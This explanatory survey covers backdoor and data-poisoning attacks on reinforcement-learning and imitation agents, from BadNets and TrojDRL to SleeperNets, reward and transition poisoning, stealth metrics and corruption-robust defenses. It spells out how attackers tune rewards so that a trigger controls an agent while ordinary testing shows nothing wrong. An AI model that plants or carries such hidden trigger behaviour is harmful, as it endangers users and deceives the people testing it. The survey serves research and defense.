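# Backdoor and data poisoning attacks on sequential decision-making agents

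## What is a backdoor in an agent that acts step by step?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning system. The system works normally until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in what it observes, and then it does what the attacker chose. A sequential decision-making agent is a program that takes one action after another, for example to steer a car, move a robot arm or play a game, and each action affects the situation it faces next. Such agents usually learn their behaviour from data, so an attacker who can tamper with the data can shape the behaviour. Researchers demonstrated backdoors in image classifiers in 2017 and extended them to agents in 2019.

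### How an agent acts and learns

OpenAI's online tutorial *Part 1: Key Concepts in RL* describes reinforcement learning as the study of how agents learn by trial and error. When a self-driving car approaches a red light, for example, the state is the whole situation, including the colour of the light and the position and speed of the car and everything near it. The car's cameras capture only part of the state, called an observation, though papers often write "state" for both. The action is what the car does in the next moment, here either braking or driving on. After each action, the car receives a reward, a number that scores the step. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the car uses to pick an action based on what it observes. Many policies give each possible action a probability, written $\pi(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$. One drive is an episode, and its sequence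 of states, actions and rewards is a trajectory.

The agent's goal is a high return, the sum of rewards over the episode with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates how the discount factor $\gamma$ weights future rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent has a slight incentive to reach the reward sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to looking about two seconds ahead.

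The red-light example can be worked through with invented rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$. Braking gives −1 immediately for lost time, 0 on the next step while the car waits, and +10 when it crosses on green, for a return of −1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 7.1. Driving on gives +1 immediately and then −20 for a collision that ends the episode, for a return of 1 − 18 = −17. These two returns are Q-values. The Q-value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return when the policy picks the current action as well. Braking has the higher Q-value by 24.1, even though driving on has the higher immediate reward.

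Agents can learn their policies online or offline. An online learner collects experience by acting with its latest policy, uses that experience to improve the policy, and repeats the process. Many online methods also store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe the offline approach as learning from a dataset that some other policy, possibly an unknown one, collected once. The learner does not interact with the environment until training is over. This is useful when fresh experience is expensive to collect, as in robotics, or dangerous to collect, as on the road or in a hospital.

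Imitation learning also needs recordings, but it doesn't use rewards. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the model learns to predict a demonstrator's recorded actions "with no notion of reward" (*CoupVisor*, 2026, a paper on game strategy). An attacker can therefore influence an imitator only through the recorded observations and actions, but can also manipulate an online learner through its rewards.

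### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary for the field published by the US standards agency NIST, defines it by the attacker's control over part of the training data, whether by inserting samples or modifying them. Poisoning can simply make a model worse at its job. In a backdoor poisoning attack, the model instead learns to perform a behaviour of the attacker's choosing when an input carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. The literature uses "trojan" more or less interchangeably with "backdoor". Under the NIST definition, the trigger must also be rare in normal operation. A common trigger, such as rain for a self-driving car, would soon expose the backdoor.

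Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker manipulates only after training. In that kind of attack, which Vassilev and colleagues call evasion, nobody has tampered with the network's training, and the attacker searches for a small change to the input that causes an error. A backdoor attacker picks the trigger first and then arranges for the network to learn it, which gives far more freedom in what the trigger looks like. But the attacker has to act twice, once during training and once when the system is in use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both training and test data.

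That rule has exceptions, and so do the definitions that build on it. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) takes the usual view that backdoors in reinforcement learning are a training-time poisoning threat. But *TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) implants its backdoor by modifying a model that has already been trained, and *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) cites an earlier attack that edits a trained network's parameters without using any data. It seems cleaner to define a backdoor by the agent's resulting behavior and to treat poisoning as one way of producing it. "Control over test data" can also require less access than the phrase suggests. Some attackers alter the agent's sensor readings, but in attacks on two-player games the trigger can be a series of moves that the attacker simply plays as the opponent.

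### From image classifiers to agents

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who hires someone to train a large network, or downloads a finished one, because training is expensive. The user accepts the model if it is accurate enough on images held back for testing. A malicious trainer wants the model to pass this check and still fail on images that carry the trigger.

A backdoor could in principle be built from two networks, one that classifies the image and another that detects the trigger and overrides the first. The trainer cannot deliver this design because the user specifies the architecture, but experiments showed that a single standard network can learn both tasks. On handwritten digits, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points when the backdoor targeted a single digit. On US traffic signs, Gu and colleagues built three detectors that misclassified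 stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs in 90 to 94% of cases. Their average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1 and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the detector without a backdoor.

The averages make the attack look slightly harder to detect than it was. In one of the three detectors, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3%, which a user who tested each class separately might well have noticed. The backdoor also partly survived when Gu and colleagues retrained a US network to read Swedish signs. The trigger reduced the retrained network's accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6%, while a counterpart without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points.

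Two papers applied backdoors to agents within weeks of each other in early 2019, and each claimed to be the first. In *Design of intentional backdoors in sequential models*, Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019) trained an agent that heads for a different destination once it has seen the trigger. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti and colleagues (2019) trained game-playing agents that respond to the trigger with either an action the attacker chose or a random one.

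Moving from classifiers to agents changes the problem in two respects. One is that an agent's actions change what it observes later. A classifier that misreads a sign gives one wrong answer, and the next image arrives regardless. A car that drives through a red light finds itself in the middle of a junction. The definitions above give the exact cost of one forced action $a^+$ in state $s$, provided the agent behaves normally afterwards:

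$$V_\pi(s) - Q_\pi(s,a^+)$$

A policy that would have braked at the red light loses 7.1 − (−17) = 24.1 if it is made to drive on. On an empty road it loses nothing, because the car would have driven on anyway. So the same backdoor can be harmless or disastrous depending on when the trigger appears. Yang and colleagues showed that an agent with memory can also keep behaving differently after the trigger has gone.

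Reinforcement learning also differs from classification in using rewards instead of labels. An attacker who poisons a classifier's data can label an image with the wrong answer. A reinforcement learner's data consists of states, actions and rewards, and the algorithm works out which actions are good from the rewards that follow them, including much later ones. The algorithm therefore weighs a doctored reward against everything the agent expects to earn afterwards. The value of a state also includes the discounted value of the states that come after it, so a bonus in a state with the trigger can make earlier states look better than they are and can distort behaviour that the attacker wanted to leave alone. Imitation learning is closer to classification because the recorded action serves as the label.

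The lack of labels also makes defense harder. A standard way to repair a classifier is to remove suspicious training samples and retrain on the rest, but Kiourti and colleagues point out that this is not easy to apply to an agent. There is no list of correct actions to retrain on, and sending the agent back into the environment may expose it to more poisoned states.

Researchers now usually classify these attacks by what the trigger makes the agent do. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this distinction and illustrates it with a car. In an action-level backdoor, each trigger causes one particular action, such as a sharp turn at a critical moment. In a policy-level backdoor, the trigger switches the agent to another long-term objective or policy, such as driving to a hospital instead of a school, by any route. TrojDRL's targeted attack is action-level, and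 Yang and colleagues' attack is policy-level. The two categories can overlap, because an attacker who shows an action-level trigger repeatedly may also bring the car to the hospital. *Plan2Cleanse* instead classifies attacks by whether the trigger comes from another agent's behaviour or from a change to the observation, and each of those categories can include both action-level and policy-level backdoors.

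### The attacker's two aims

An attacker wants the backdoor to work and wants nobody to notice it. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, turn both wishes into formulas for the action-level case. Let $M$ be the task that the user wants the agent to learn, and $\pi$ the policy that honest training on $M$ produces. The attacker's tampering amounts to replacing $M$ with an altered task $M'$, and training on $M'$ produces the policy $\pi^+$. Write $\delta(s)$ for the state $s$ with the trigger added, and $a^+$ for the target action, the one the attacker wants. The attacker looks for an $M'$ that achieves

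$$\text{attack success:}\quad \max_{M'} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^+(\delta(s),a^+)\big]$$

$$\text{attack stealth:}\quad \min_{M'} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,|V^{M}_{\pi^+}(s) - V^{M}_{\pi}(s)|\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over states and over training runs. Attack success is the average probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present, and it can reach 1 at most. Attack stealth concerns the average gap in value between the tampered policy and the clean one. The superscript $M$ matters: it means that both values refer to the original task, without triggers. If the clean car's value at the red light is 7.1, and the tampered car brakes slightly late and is worth 6.9, the gap there is 0.2.

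Rathbun and colleagues call these objectives competing, since a single network has to meet both. The success formula weights every state equally, including those where the target action does no harm. The stealth formula compares only rewards, so two policies that take different but equally good routes have a gap of zero. Ma and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring action probabilities to stay close to those of the clean policy wherever the trigger is absent. For continuous actions such as a steering angle, they replace the probability of the target action with the distance between the target action and the agent's action.

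Kiourti and colleagues had defined the aims by reward, so that a backdoored agent should earn as much as a normal agent when the trigger is absent and as little as possible when it is present. They also required that the trigger make no difference to a clean agent, a condition that later formulations often omit. Without that check, an experimenter could mistake an ordinary weakness of the network, the kind that adversarial examples exploit, for a backdoor.

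### Measuring an attack

In experiments the two aims become two percentages. The attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the agent does what the attacker chose. Benign performance is how well the backdoored agent does its intended task when no trigger is present. Dai and colleagues measure the success rate over 100 episodes with one triggered step in each, and count a success only if every component of the action falls within a tolerance of the target. For benign performance they divide the backdoored policy's return by the clean policy's return and average the result. Papers often merge the two figures into their harmonic mean:

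$$\frac{2 \times \text{success rate} \times \text{benign performance}}{\text{success rate} + \text{benign performance}}$$

Neither figure means much alone. Suppose the target action is "drive on", and compare three made-up policies.

| Policy | Attack success rate | Benign performance | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on always, trigger or not | 100% | 5% | 10% |
| Clean policy that drives on in 60% of states anyway | 60% | 100% | 75% |
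| Policy with a working backdoor | 95% | 98% | 96% |

The car that always drives on has a perfect success rate but is useless to the attacker, because nobody would put it on the road. The harmonic mean gives it a low score, whereas an ordinary average would give it 52.5%. But the clean policy, which has no backdoor, still gets 75%. Counting how often a clean agent takes the target action in the same triggered states, as Kiourti and colleagues did, solves this by providing a baseline for judging the success rate.

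The choice of target action can also affect how often an attack succeeds. On one simulated walking task, Dai and colleagues measured success rates from 11% to 100% when they changed little besides the target action. A high rate reported for one convenient action may therefore reflect the choice of action more than the attack method.

Many tasks have negative returns, which makes the ratio of a backdoored policy's return to a clean policy's a misleading measure of benign performance. If the clean policy earns −100 and the backdoored one earns −200, the ratio is 2, even though the backdoored policy did worse. Ma and colleagues avoid this by rescaling returns using a lower and an upper bound. With bounds of −500 and 0, the clean policy scores 0.8 and the backdoored one scores 0.6.

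The last common figure is the poisoning rate, the share of training data that the attacker alters. TrojDRL's targeted attack altered about 20,000 of 80 million training states, which is a fair amount of tampering even though the rate is only 0.025%. Rates from different papers may not be directly comparable, because some authors count steps and others count whole trajectories. In a dataset of 1,000 trajectories with 1,000 steps each, an attacker who changes one step in each of three trajectories has poisoned 0.3% of the trajectories but 0.0003% of the steps.

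## What can poisoned data do without a trigger?

An attacker who does not need the agent to look normal can skip the trigger and use poisoned data to change how the agent behaves in ordinary situations. The attacker then has nothing left to do after training. Some attackers only want the agent to perform badly, but most of the theory concerns attackers with a target policy, which specifies what the agent should do in every state.

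An attacker can easily make an imitation learner adopt a target policy. *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, a 2022 conference tutorial from MPI-SWS, notes that the attacker can replace the recorded actions with those of the target policy, and behaviour cloning will copy them. Against a reinforcement learner, the attacker has to alter the rewards, or how the environment responds, until the target policy performs best.

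### The smallest change that makes a chosen policy optimal

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, wrote this down as an optimisation problem. Their offline learner estimates from its records how the environment responds and what each action pays, and then computes the best policy for the estimated environment. The attacker may rewrite the rewards and nothing else. Let $r^0$ be the recorded rewards, $r$ the altered ones, $\pi^\dagger$ the target policy, and $\hat P$ and $\hat R$ the learner's estimates of transitions and rewards. The attacker solves

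$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r - r^0\rVert \quad\text{subject to}$$

$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\, Q(s',\pi^\dagger(s'))$$

$$Q(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ \ge\ Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and every } a \neq \pi^\dagger(s)$$

The attacker minimises the overall size of the changes, since small changes take less effort and are less likely to be noticed. The equation for $Q$ gives the values the learner will compute from the altered data. Each value is the average recorded reward for an action plus the discounted value of following the target policy afterwards. The inequality requires the target action's value to exceed that of every other action by at least $\varepsilon$ in every state. Without this margin, the target policy could tie with another policy, and the learner might pick the other one.

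The smallest example in the paper has two states. Staying in the current state gives a reward of 1, moving to the other state gives 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, so staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9. For an attacker who wants the agent always to move, with a margin of 1, the best attack is to swap the rewards, which makes moving worth 10 and staying worth 9.

With finitely many states and actions, the problem always has a solution if every action appears at least once in the data for every state. Ma, Sun and colleagues proved this by showing that each table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one table of rewards, so the attacker can choose any table in which the target actions have the highest Q-values and find rewards that produce it. The proof assumes that the attacker can set rewards to any number.

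They also bounded the cost. Let $Q^0$ be the Q-values from the honest data, and let $\Delta$ be the largest amount, over all states, by which the target action falls short of the best alternative, plus the margin. If the attacker minimises the largest single change to a reward, that change satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\gamma)\,\Delta \ \le\ \max_t |r_t - r^0_t| \ \le\ \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\gamma)\,\Delta$$

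In the two-state example, $\Delta$ is 10 − 9 + 1 = 2, so the bounds place the largest change between 0.1 and 1.9. The actual value is 1. Both bounds grow with $\Delta$, so a small change is enough to impose a policy that is nearly as good as the honest one, while a disastrous policy tends to require a larger change. For the car at the red light, $\Delta$ would be 24.1 plus the margin.

Ma, Sun and colleagues also attacked a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic loss. The attacker has fewer target policies to choose from here, because the target must be the best controller for some admissible quadratic loss. Their simulated vehicle learned from 400 recorded steps. It drove to the origin when trained on clean data and to a point one unit away when trained on poisoned data. The changes to the rewards had a total size of 0.73, compared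 with 112.94 for the rewards themselves, or roughly 0.04 per step compared with 5.6. This is very little tampering, but it also changed the behaviour only modestly, since the two controllers had almost identical steering gains and differed mainly in a constant offset. The attacker also needed to see the whole dataset and know exactly how the learner made its estimates.

### Poisoning the environment while the agent learns

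Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, studied an attacker who knows the true environment but not the agent's algorithm, and who can alter either the rewards or the transitions. Their agent maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited time, without discounting. They assumed that every policy keeps returning to every state. The attack must make the target policy earn at least $\varepsilon$ more per step than any other policy, and they proved that it is enough to check the policies that differ from the target in a single state. With 100 states and two actions, that means 100 comparisons instead of about $10^{30}$.

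In this setting, reward poisoning is again always possible, but transition poisoning is not. If every state gives the same reward, for instance, changing the transitions cannot make one policy earn more than another. Rakhsha and colleagues showed that transition poisoning is possible if the target action gives enough extra immediate reward, or leads to sufficiently better states, to outweigh its initial disadvantage. In a simulation with four states, reward poisoning worked at every margin they tried, up to 1, while transition poisoning became impossible above 0.85. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) extends the analysis to attackers who manipulate both rewards and transitions.

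For online learners the results rest on regret, the total reward that a learner gives up compared with following the best policy from the start. Standard algorithms guarantee that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$. The attack turns that guarantee against the learner. In the poisoned environment the target policy is the best one, so a learner that is good at finding the best policy will find the attacker's. The expected number of steps on which it departs from the target policy is at most

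$$\frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\text{Regret}(T)] + 2\lVert V^{\pi^\dagger}\rVert_\infty\Big)$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is a share of time, at most 1, and the last term accounts for the head start that some starting states give. A wider margin means fewer departures but requires larger changes. The attacker's cost per step also shrinks towards zero if the attacker leaves the rewards and transitions of the target actions unchanged. Once the attack works, the agent takes those actions nearly all the time, so altering them would add to the cost on almost every step.

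### When poisoning fails

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that a fixed reward range, which is common in real reward signals, can make an attack fail. The agent learns over $T$ episodes of fixed length, and every reward lies between 0 and 1, before and after tampering. The attacker may intervene only when the agent departs from the target policy, which keeps the amount of tampering low.

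Their counterexample has two states and episodes of two steps. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving gives 1. The target policy always stays, so from the first state it earns 0.5. An agent that moves first and then stays earns the reward for moving plus 0.6. The attacker can lower the reward for moving to 0 but cannot change the 0.6, because staying is a target action. The alternative therefore still earns at least 0.6, more than the target policy. Raising the reward for staying in the first state above 0.3 would make the target policy better, but the attacker would have to do this in every episode, and the total change to the rewards would grow in proportion to $T$.

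Replacing the agent's actions while leaving the rewards alone also fails here, but narrowly, because the attacker can achieve a tie at 0.5 and success requires a strict win. Liu and Lai (2021) attacked through actions alone in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, but they had to restrict the choice of target policy. According to MPI-SWS, the target action must not be the worst one in any state. In the counterexample, staying in the first state is the worst action.

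An attacker who can alter both rewards and actions faces no such obstacle. Rangi and colleagues proved that this attacker can impose any target policy on any learner whose regret is of order $\sqrt T$, using total tampering of order $\sqrt T$ and without knowing the environment beforehand. If rewards are unbounded, altering rewards alone is enough, with tampering of the same order. Over a million episodes, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, so the average tampering per episode is tiny, ignoring constants and logarithms.

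The counterexample proves that resistant environments exist but gives no general way to recognise them. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides a test that applies when rewards and transitions are linear functions of a list of features. The test computes $\varepsilon^*$, the largest margin an attacker could give the target policy while leaving the rewards of target actions unchanged and keeping the altered reward function within a size limit. If $\varepsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker can steer any learner with slowly growing regret, and the total change to the rewards also grows more slowly than $T$. If it is zero or negative, no such attack works against every learner of this kind. For the two-state counterexample, $\varepsilon^*$ is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

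The paper calls such environments "intrinsically robust", which slightly overstates its theorem. For negative $\varepsilon^*$, the proof shows that one standard algorithm resists the attack, but it leaves open whether another algorithm in the same environment would too. The experiments used learned linear approximations of three simulated control tasks. Attacks produced the target behaviour in 97 to 100% of the cases that the test classed as vulnerable, and failed in 88 to 93% of the cases it classed as robust. But learning the approximation involves chance, so the same task could be classed as vulnerable in one run and robust in the next. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction may not hold for the original task.

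### Misbehaviour in one chosen state

Poisoned data can also make an agent misbehave in a single situation, an attack that falls between changing its policy more broadly and planting a backdoor. In *Execute Order 66*, Foley, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) trained game-playing agents to misbehave in one preselected state that the agents never encountered during training. For a self-driving car, this state might be the view of one particular road. The attacker waits for the situation to arise and doesn't need to add a trigger.

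Foley and colleagues changed the pixels of some training observations too slightly for a person to notice, and left rewards and actions unchanged. The changes made each training update also push the network towards the attacker's chosen action in a target state. In the simple game Breakout, the agents took whichever of the four actions the attacker wanted, with no loss of overall performance. The attack was harder in Seaquest, which has 18 actions. Clean agents chose "left" in the target state 0.1% of the time. Agents poisoned to go left did so 93% of the time, but their average score was 948, compared with 1,696 for clean agents. The score held up only when the attacker wanted an action close to what a clean agent would have done.

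The paper describes the altered share of the data as very small, but in Seaquest it was a quarter of the observations. The attacker also needed continuous access to the agent's parameters, because these agents discard old experience and the poison has to suit the current policy. When Foley and colleagues computed the poison on a different agent, it failed even when they altered all of the training data. In one variant of the attack, the cue was a watermark that could appear in any state, which makes that variant a backdoor.

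### Learning from data that someone has corrupted

Researchers have also studied how well an agent can do after an attacker alters a share $p$ of its data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proved that some damage is unavoidable. In a linear environment with $d$ features, any offline learner can fall short of the best policy by an amount of order $d\,p$, even if the attacker changes only the rewards. Robust methods for ordinary supervised learning avoid the dependence on $d$. Zhang and colleagues found algorithms that come close to the $d\,p$ limit. But they also proved that no learner can adapt to an unknown $p$ when the data do not cover all the relevant behaviour. In that case the learner must be given $p$ in advance, and a user who suspects tampering will rarely know it.

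Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, went beyond linear environments with an algorithm that needs records of only one good policy, though it too must know the amount of corruption. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, covered the case of more features than recorded trajectories, where earlier bounds are too loose to be useful. If only $s$ of the features matter and the records cover one good policy, the loss from corruption is of order $\sqrt{s\,p}$, multiplied by factors for episode length and the quality of the coverage. The square root is a weakness because a poisoning rate of 1% enters the bound as 10%. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) has the same square root in its bound for several agents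 learning from human preferences. The established lower bounds are linear in $p$ but assume full coverage, so it is unclear whether learners with less coverage could improve on the square root.

Online learners can fare better. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound in which the extra regret grows with the square root of the total corruption, so four times as much tampering about doubles the bound on extra regret. The bound applies when the learner sees the whole reward function after each episode. In that setting, an attacker has to alter more than the few rewards the agent collects.

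All these bounds measure the distance to an optimal policy that nobody can compute in practice, and they omit constants. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead calculated a guarantee in actual points for a particular trained agent. They add noise during training, using differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any few records can influence the result. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, one version of the guarantee is

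$$J(\tilde\pi) \ \ge\ e^{-c}\,\big(J(\pi) - b\,\delta\big)$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\pi$ comes from clean data and $\tilde\pi$ from poisoned data. The numbers $c$ and $\delta$ describe how far the poison can shift the outcome of training; more noise makes the guarantee stronger.

In the game Freeway, the method guaranteed at least half of the original performance with 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, or about 70 of 976, and in Breakout with 2.05%. For an earlier method, COPA, the figures were 0.008% and 0.0075%. The comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because COPA certifies the reward of specific, shortened games rather than an average. The highest level of noise also lowered the average score of one type of agent from 20.1 to 16.0 in Freeway and from 385 to 268 in Breakout. A second certificate guarantees that the agent's action in a given state would stay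 the same, which could in principle cover states that contain a trigger.

### What ordinary testing can catch

A poisoned policy like the one Ma, Sun and colleagues produced can be detected by watching it act. Their vehicle stops in the wrong place on every drive, so anyone who knows where it should stop will notice. Scores are a less reliable way to detect the attack, because the attacker's target policy earns the highest return under the poisoned rewards. A tester who calculates scores using rewards from the same tampered source will find nothing wrong.

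Researchers at MPI-SWS treat a backdoor as policy poisoning with a special target policy. This policy matches the optimal policy in every state that the optimal policy visits, and does harm only in trigger states outside that set. A tester who runs the agent in its normal environment sees only optimal behavior and no sign of the attack, no matter how many episodes the test lasts.

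## How does a trigger come to control a single action?

An agent that maximises reward will respond to a trigger only if responding seems to increase its reward. To plant an action-level backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training observations and makes the target action look like the best choice in each of them. The attacker leaves the rest of the data unchanged, so the agent also learns its normal task.

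To look best, the target action needs the highest Q-value in states with the trigger. Suppose the attacker sets the reward there to $r_+$ for the target action and $r_-$ for any other action. The agent also counts what happens afterwards. If the target action leads to state $s_+$ and the best alternative leads to state $s_*$, the target action wins when

$$r_+ - r_- \;>\; \gamma\,\big(V(s_*) - V(s_+)\big)$$

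The left side is the difference in reward that the attacker creates. The right side is the later reward that the agent expects to lose by taking the target action. At the red light, braking leads to a state with a value of 9 and driving on leads to a collision with a value of −20, so the right side is 0.9 × 29 = 26.1. If the attacker gives a reward of 1 for driving on and −1 for braking, the difference is only 2, and the car will still brake. On an empty road, where driving on doesn't reduce later reward, the same rewards are enough to make the car drive on.

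### Fixed rewards

The attack in *TrojDRL*, from 2019, used these two rewards: 1 for the target action and −1 for any other action whenever the trigger was present. Its agents were actor-critic learners, which have one network that chooses actions and another that estimates the value of each state. Training makes an action more likely if it has a positive advantage, meaning that it does better than the agent's average action in that state:

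$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Because the advantage is relative, the attacker has to penalize other actions in triggered states as well as reward the target action. If every action earned 1 there, the second network would learn that these states are valuable, and no action would have an advantage over another. With the penalty, and ignoring later rewards, triggered states have a value of 0 for an agent that takes the target action half the time, so the target action has an advantage of 1 and the others −1. As the agent learns to link the trigger to the target action, it takes that action more often, the value of these states approaches 1, and the action's advantage approaches 0.

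In a stronger version of the attack, the attacker also forces the agent to take the target action on some triggered steps, so it receives the reward more often. The attacker can instead make the agent act at random by rewarding random actions, but this took more poisoned states than the targeted attack.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack on six Atari games. Agents with a targeted backdoor took the target action in 99 to 100% of triggered states, while clean agents nearly always spread their choices over several actions. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, the researchers also kept the trigger on screen and counted the steps until the agent lost a life. A clean agent lasted 723 steps on average, and agents with a targeted backdoor lasted 24 or 26. The ball takes about 20 steps to return to the paddle, so the backdoored agents typically missed one of the next balls.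 Without the trigger, backdoored agents lasted 621 to 741 steps and a clean agent lasted 613, a small difference given how much individual games varied.

Breakout, however, favours the attacker. One wrong move rarely lowers the agent's return, because the paddle usually has time to get back. The right side of the inequality is therefore close to zero, and almost any reward for the target action is enough.

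### Two ways a fixed reward can fail

Rathbun and colleagues proved in the SleeperNets paper that fixed rewards cannot work for every task. Their example is an attacker who, in triggered states, gives a reward of $c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other action. They construct one task in which this backdoor fails and another in which it damages normal behaviour.

In the task where the backdoor fails, the target action earns $c$ and nothing more. The alternative, $a_1$, costs $c$ immediately but leads to a state that pays $c$ on every later step:

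$$Q(a^+) = c, \qquad Q(a_1) = -c + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,c$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the alternative is worth $98c$, so the agent ignores the trigger. The target action is worth less than the alternative whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 2/3. (The published proof gives 1/2 because it does not discount the first of the later rewards, but the conclusion is the same.) Increasing $c$ does not solve the problem in general, because for any $c$ there is a similar task with correspondingly large rewards.

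The other task has two routes to a finish that pays $c$. The fast route passes through one intermediate state and the slow route through two. The trigger appears in each intermediate state with probability $\beta$, the poisoning rate, and the agent has already learned to collect the bonus of $c$ when it does. The routes are then worth

$$Q(\text{fast}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2 c, \qquad Q(\text{slow}) = \gamma\beta c + \gamma^2\beta c + \gamma^3 c$$

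The slow route is better when $\gamma > 1-\beta$. An agent trained on this data takes a detour even when no trigger is present, because the detour gives it another chance at a bonus.

This second result seems less of a problem for the attacker at realistic poisoning rates if the bonus is no larger than the reward for finishing. At $\beta = 0.3\%$, the agent then prefers the detour only if $\gamma$ is above 0.997. A larger bonus lowers that threshold. If the reward for finishing is 1 and the bonus is $c$, the agent prefers the detour when $\beta c > 1 - \gamma$, so at the same poisoning rate and $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 3.4 is enough. An attacker who raises the bonus to make the agent choose the target action therefore risks distorting its normal behaviour.

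When Rathbun and colleagues ran the fixed-reward attack on a car-racing game, a smaller bonus gave an attack success rate of 18.1% and benign performance of 96.2%. A larger bonus raised the success rate to 73.0% but cut benign performance to 26.6%.

### Rewards that cancel the future

SleeperNets replaces the fixed reward with one that depends on the next state. In a triggered state, the agent receives 1 for the target action or 0 for any other, minus the discounted value of the next state. This subtraction cancels out what the agent earns or loses later, so its return from the triggered state depends only on whether it takes the target action.

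At the red light, driving on leads to a loss of 20 on the next step, which counts as −18. The attacker therefore sets the reward for driving on to 1 + 18 = 19, which brings its total to 1. Braking leads to later rewards worth 8.1, so the attacker sets its reward to 0 − 8.1 = −8.1, which brings its total to 0. The total for driving on is now 1 higher than the total for braking, and the difference would be the same in any other state.

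The attacker also has to protect the agent's normal behaviour. The red light is worth 7.1 to the car without the trigger but at most 1 with it. If nothing else changed, the car would learn to avoid the road leading to that light, so the attacker adds 0.9 × (7.1 − 1) = 5.49 to the reward on the step before.

The theory rests on two equations. As before, $M$ is the original task, $M'$ the altered one, and $\delta(s)$ the state $s$ with the trigger added. For every policy $\pi$,

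$$V^{M'}_{\pi}(\delta(s)) = \pi(\delta(s),a^+), \qquad V^{M'}_{\pi}(s) = V^{M}_{\pi}(s)$$

In the left equation, the value of a triggered state equals the probability that the agent takes the target action there. A policy is therefore optimal in triggered states if and only if it takes the target action with probability 1, which is the theorem on attack success. In the right equation, a state without the trigger has the same value in both tasks, so a policy is optimal in the normal states of $M'$ if and only if it is optimal in $M$, which is the theorem on stealth. Together, the theorems mean that the attacker no longer has to trade success against stealth, at least when the learner finds an optimal policy.

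The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally, that each one corresponds to a single normal state, and that the attacker knows the value of every state under the agent's current policy. A real attacker has to estimate these values from finished episodes. Deep reinforcement learning is also not guaranteed to reach an optimal policy, so the theorems describe the policy that training should produce but do not establish that it will.

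SleeperNets reached 100% attack success in the video games Breakout and Q*bert, and the poisoned agents' average scores were no lower than those of clean agents. In Breakout, the attack altered as little as 0.001% of the training steps. But the fixed-reward attack also reached 99.8% success in Breakout and 98.4% in Q*bert, so these games do little to separate the two attacks. The gap between them was wider on other tasks, including simulated driving and robot navigation.

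The best evidence for the theory comes from switching off the subtraction of future value. This cut the success rate on car racing from 97–100% to 22–23%, but left it at 100% in Breakout. The inequality predicts this difference, since a wrong turn at speed has lasting consequences, unlike most wrong paddle movements. The comparison between attacks is less reliable because Rathbun and colleagues reported the best result for each method, and they tried six configurations of SleeperNets but only two of the fixed-reward attack.

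### When rewards have a limit

SleeperNets can require arbitrarily large rewards. The reward of 19 for driving through a red light is outside the range of the original example, where no reward exceeds 10. A reward outside the natural range is easy to spot, and many training programs clip or rescale rewards, which would erase much of the attacker's change.

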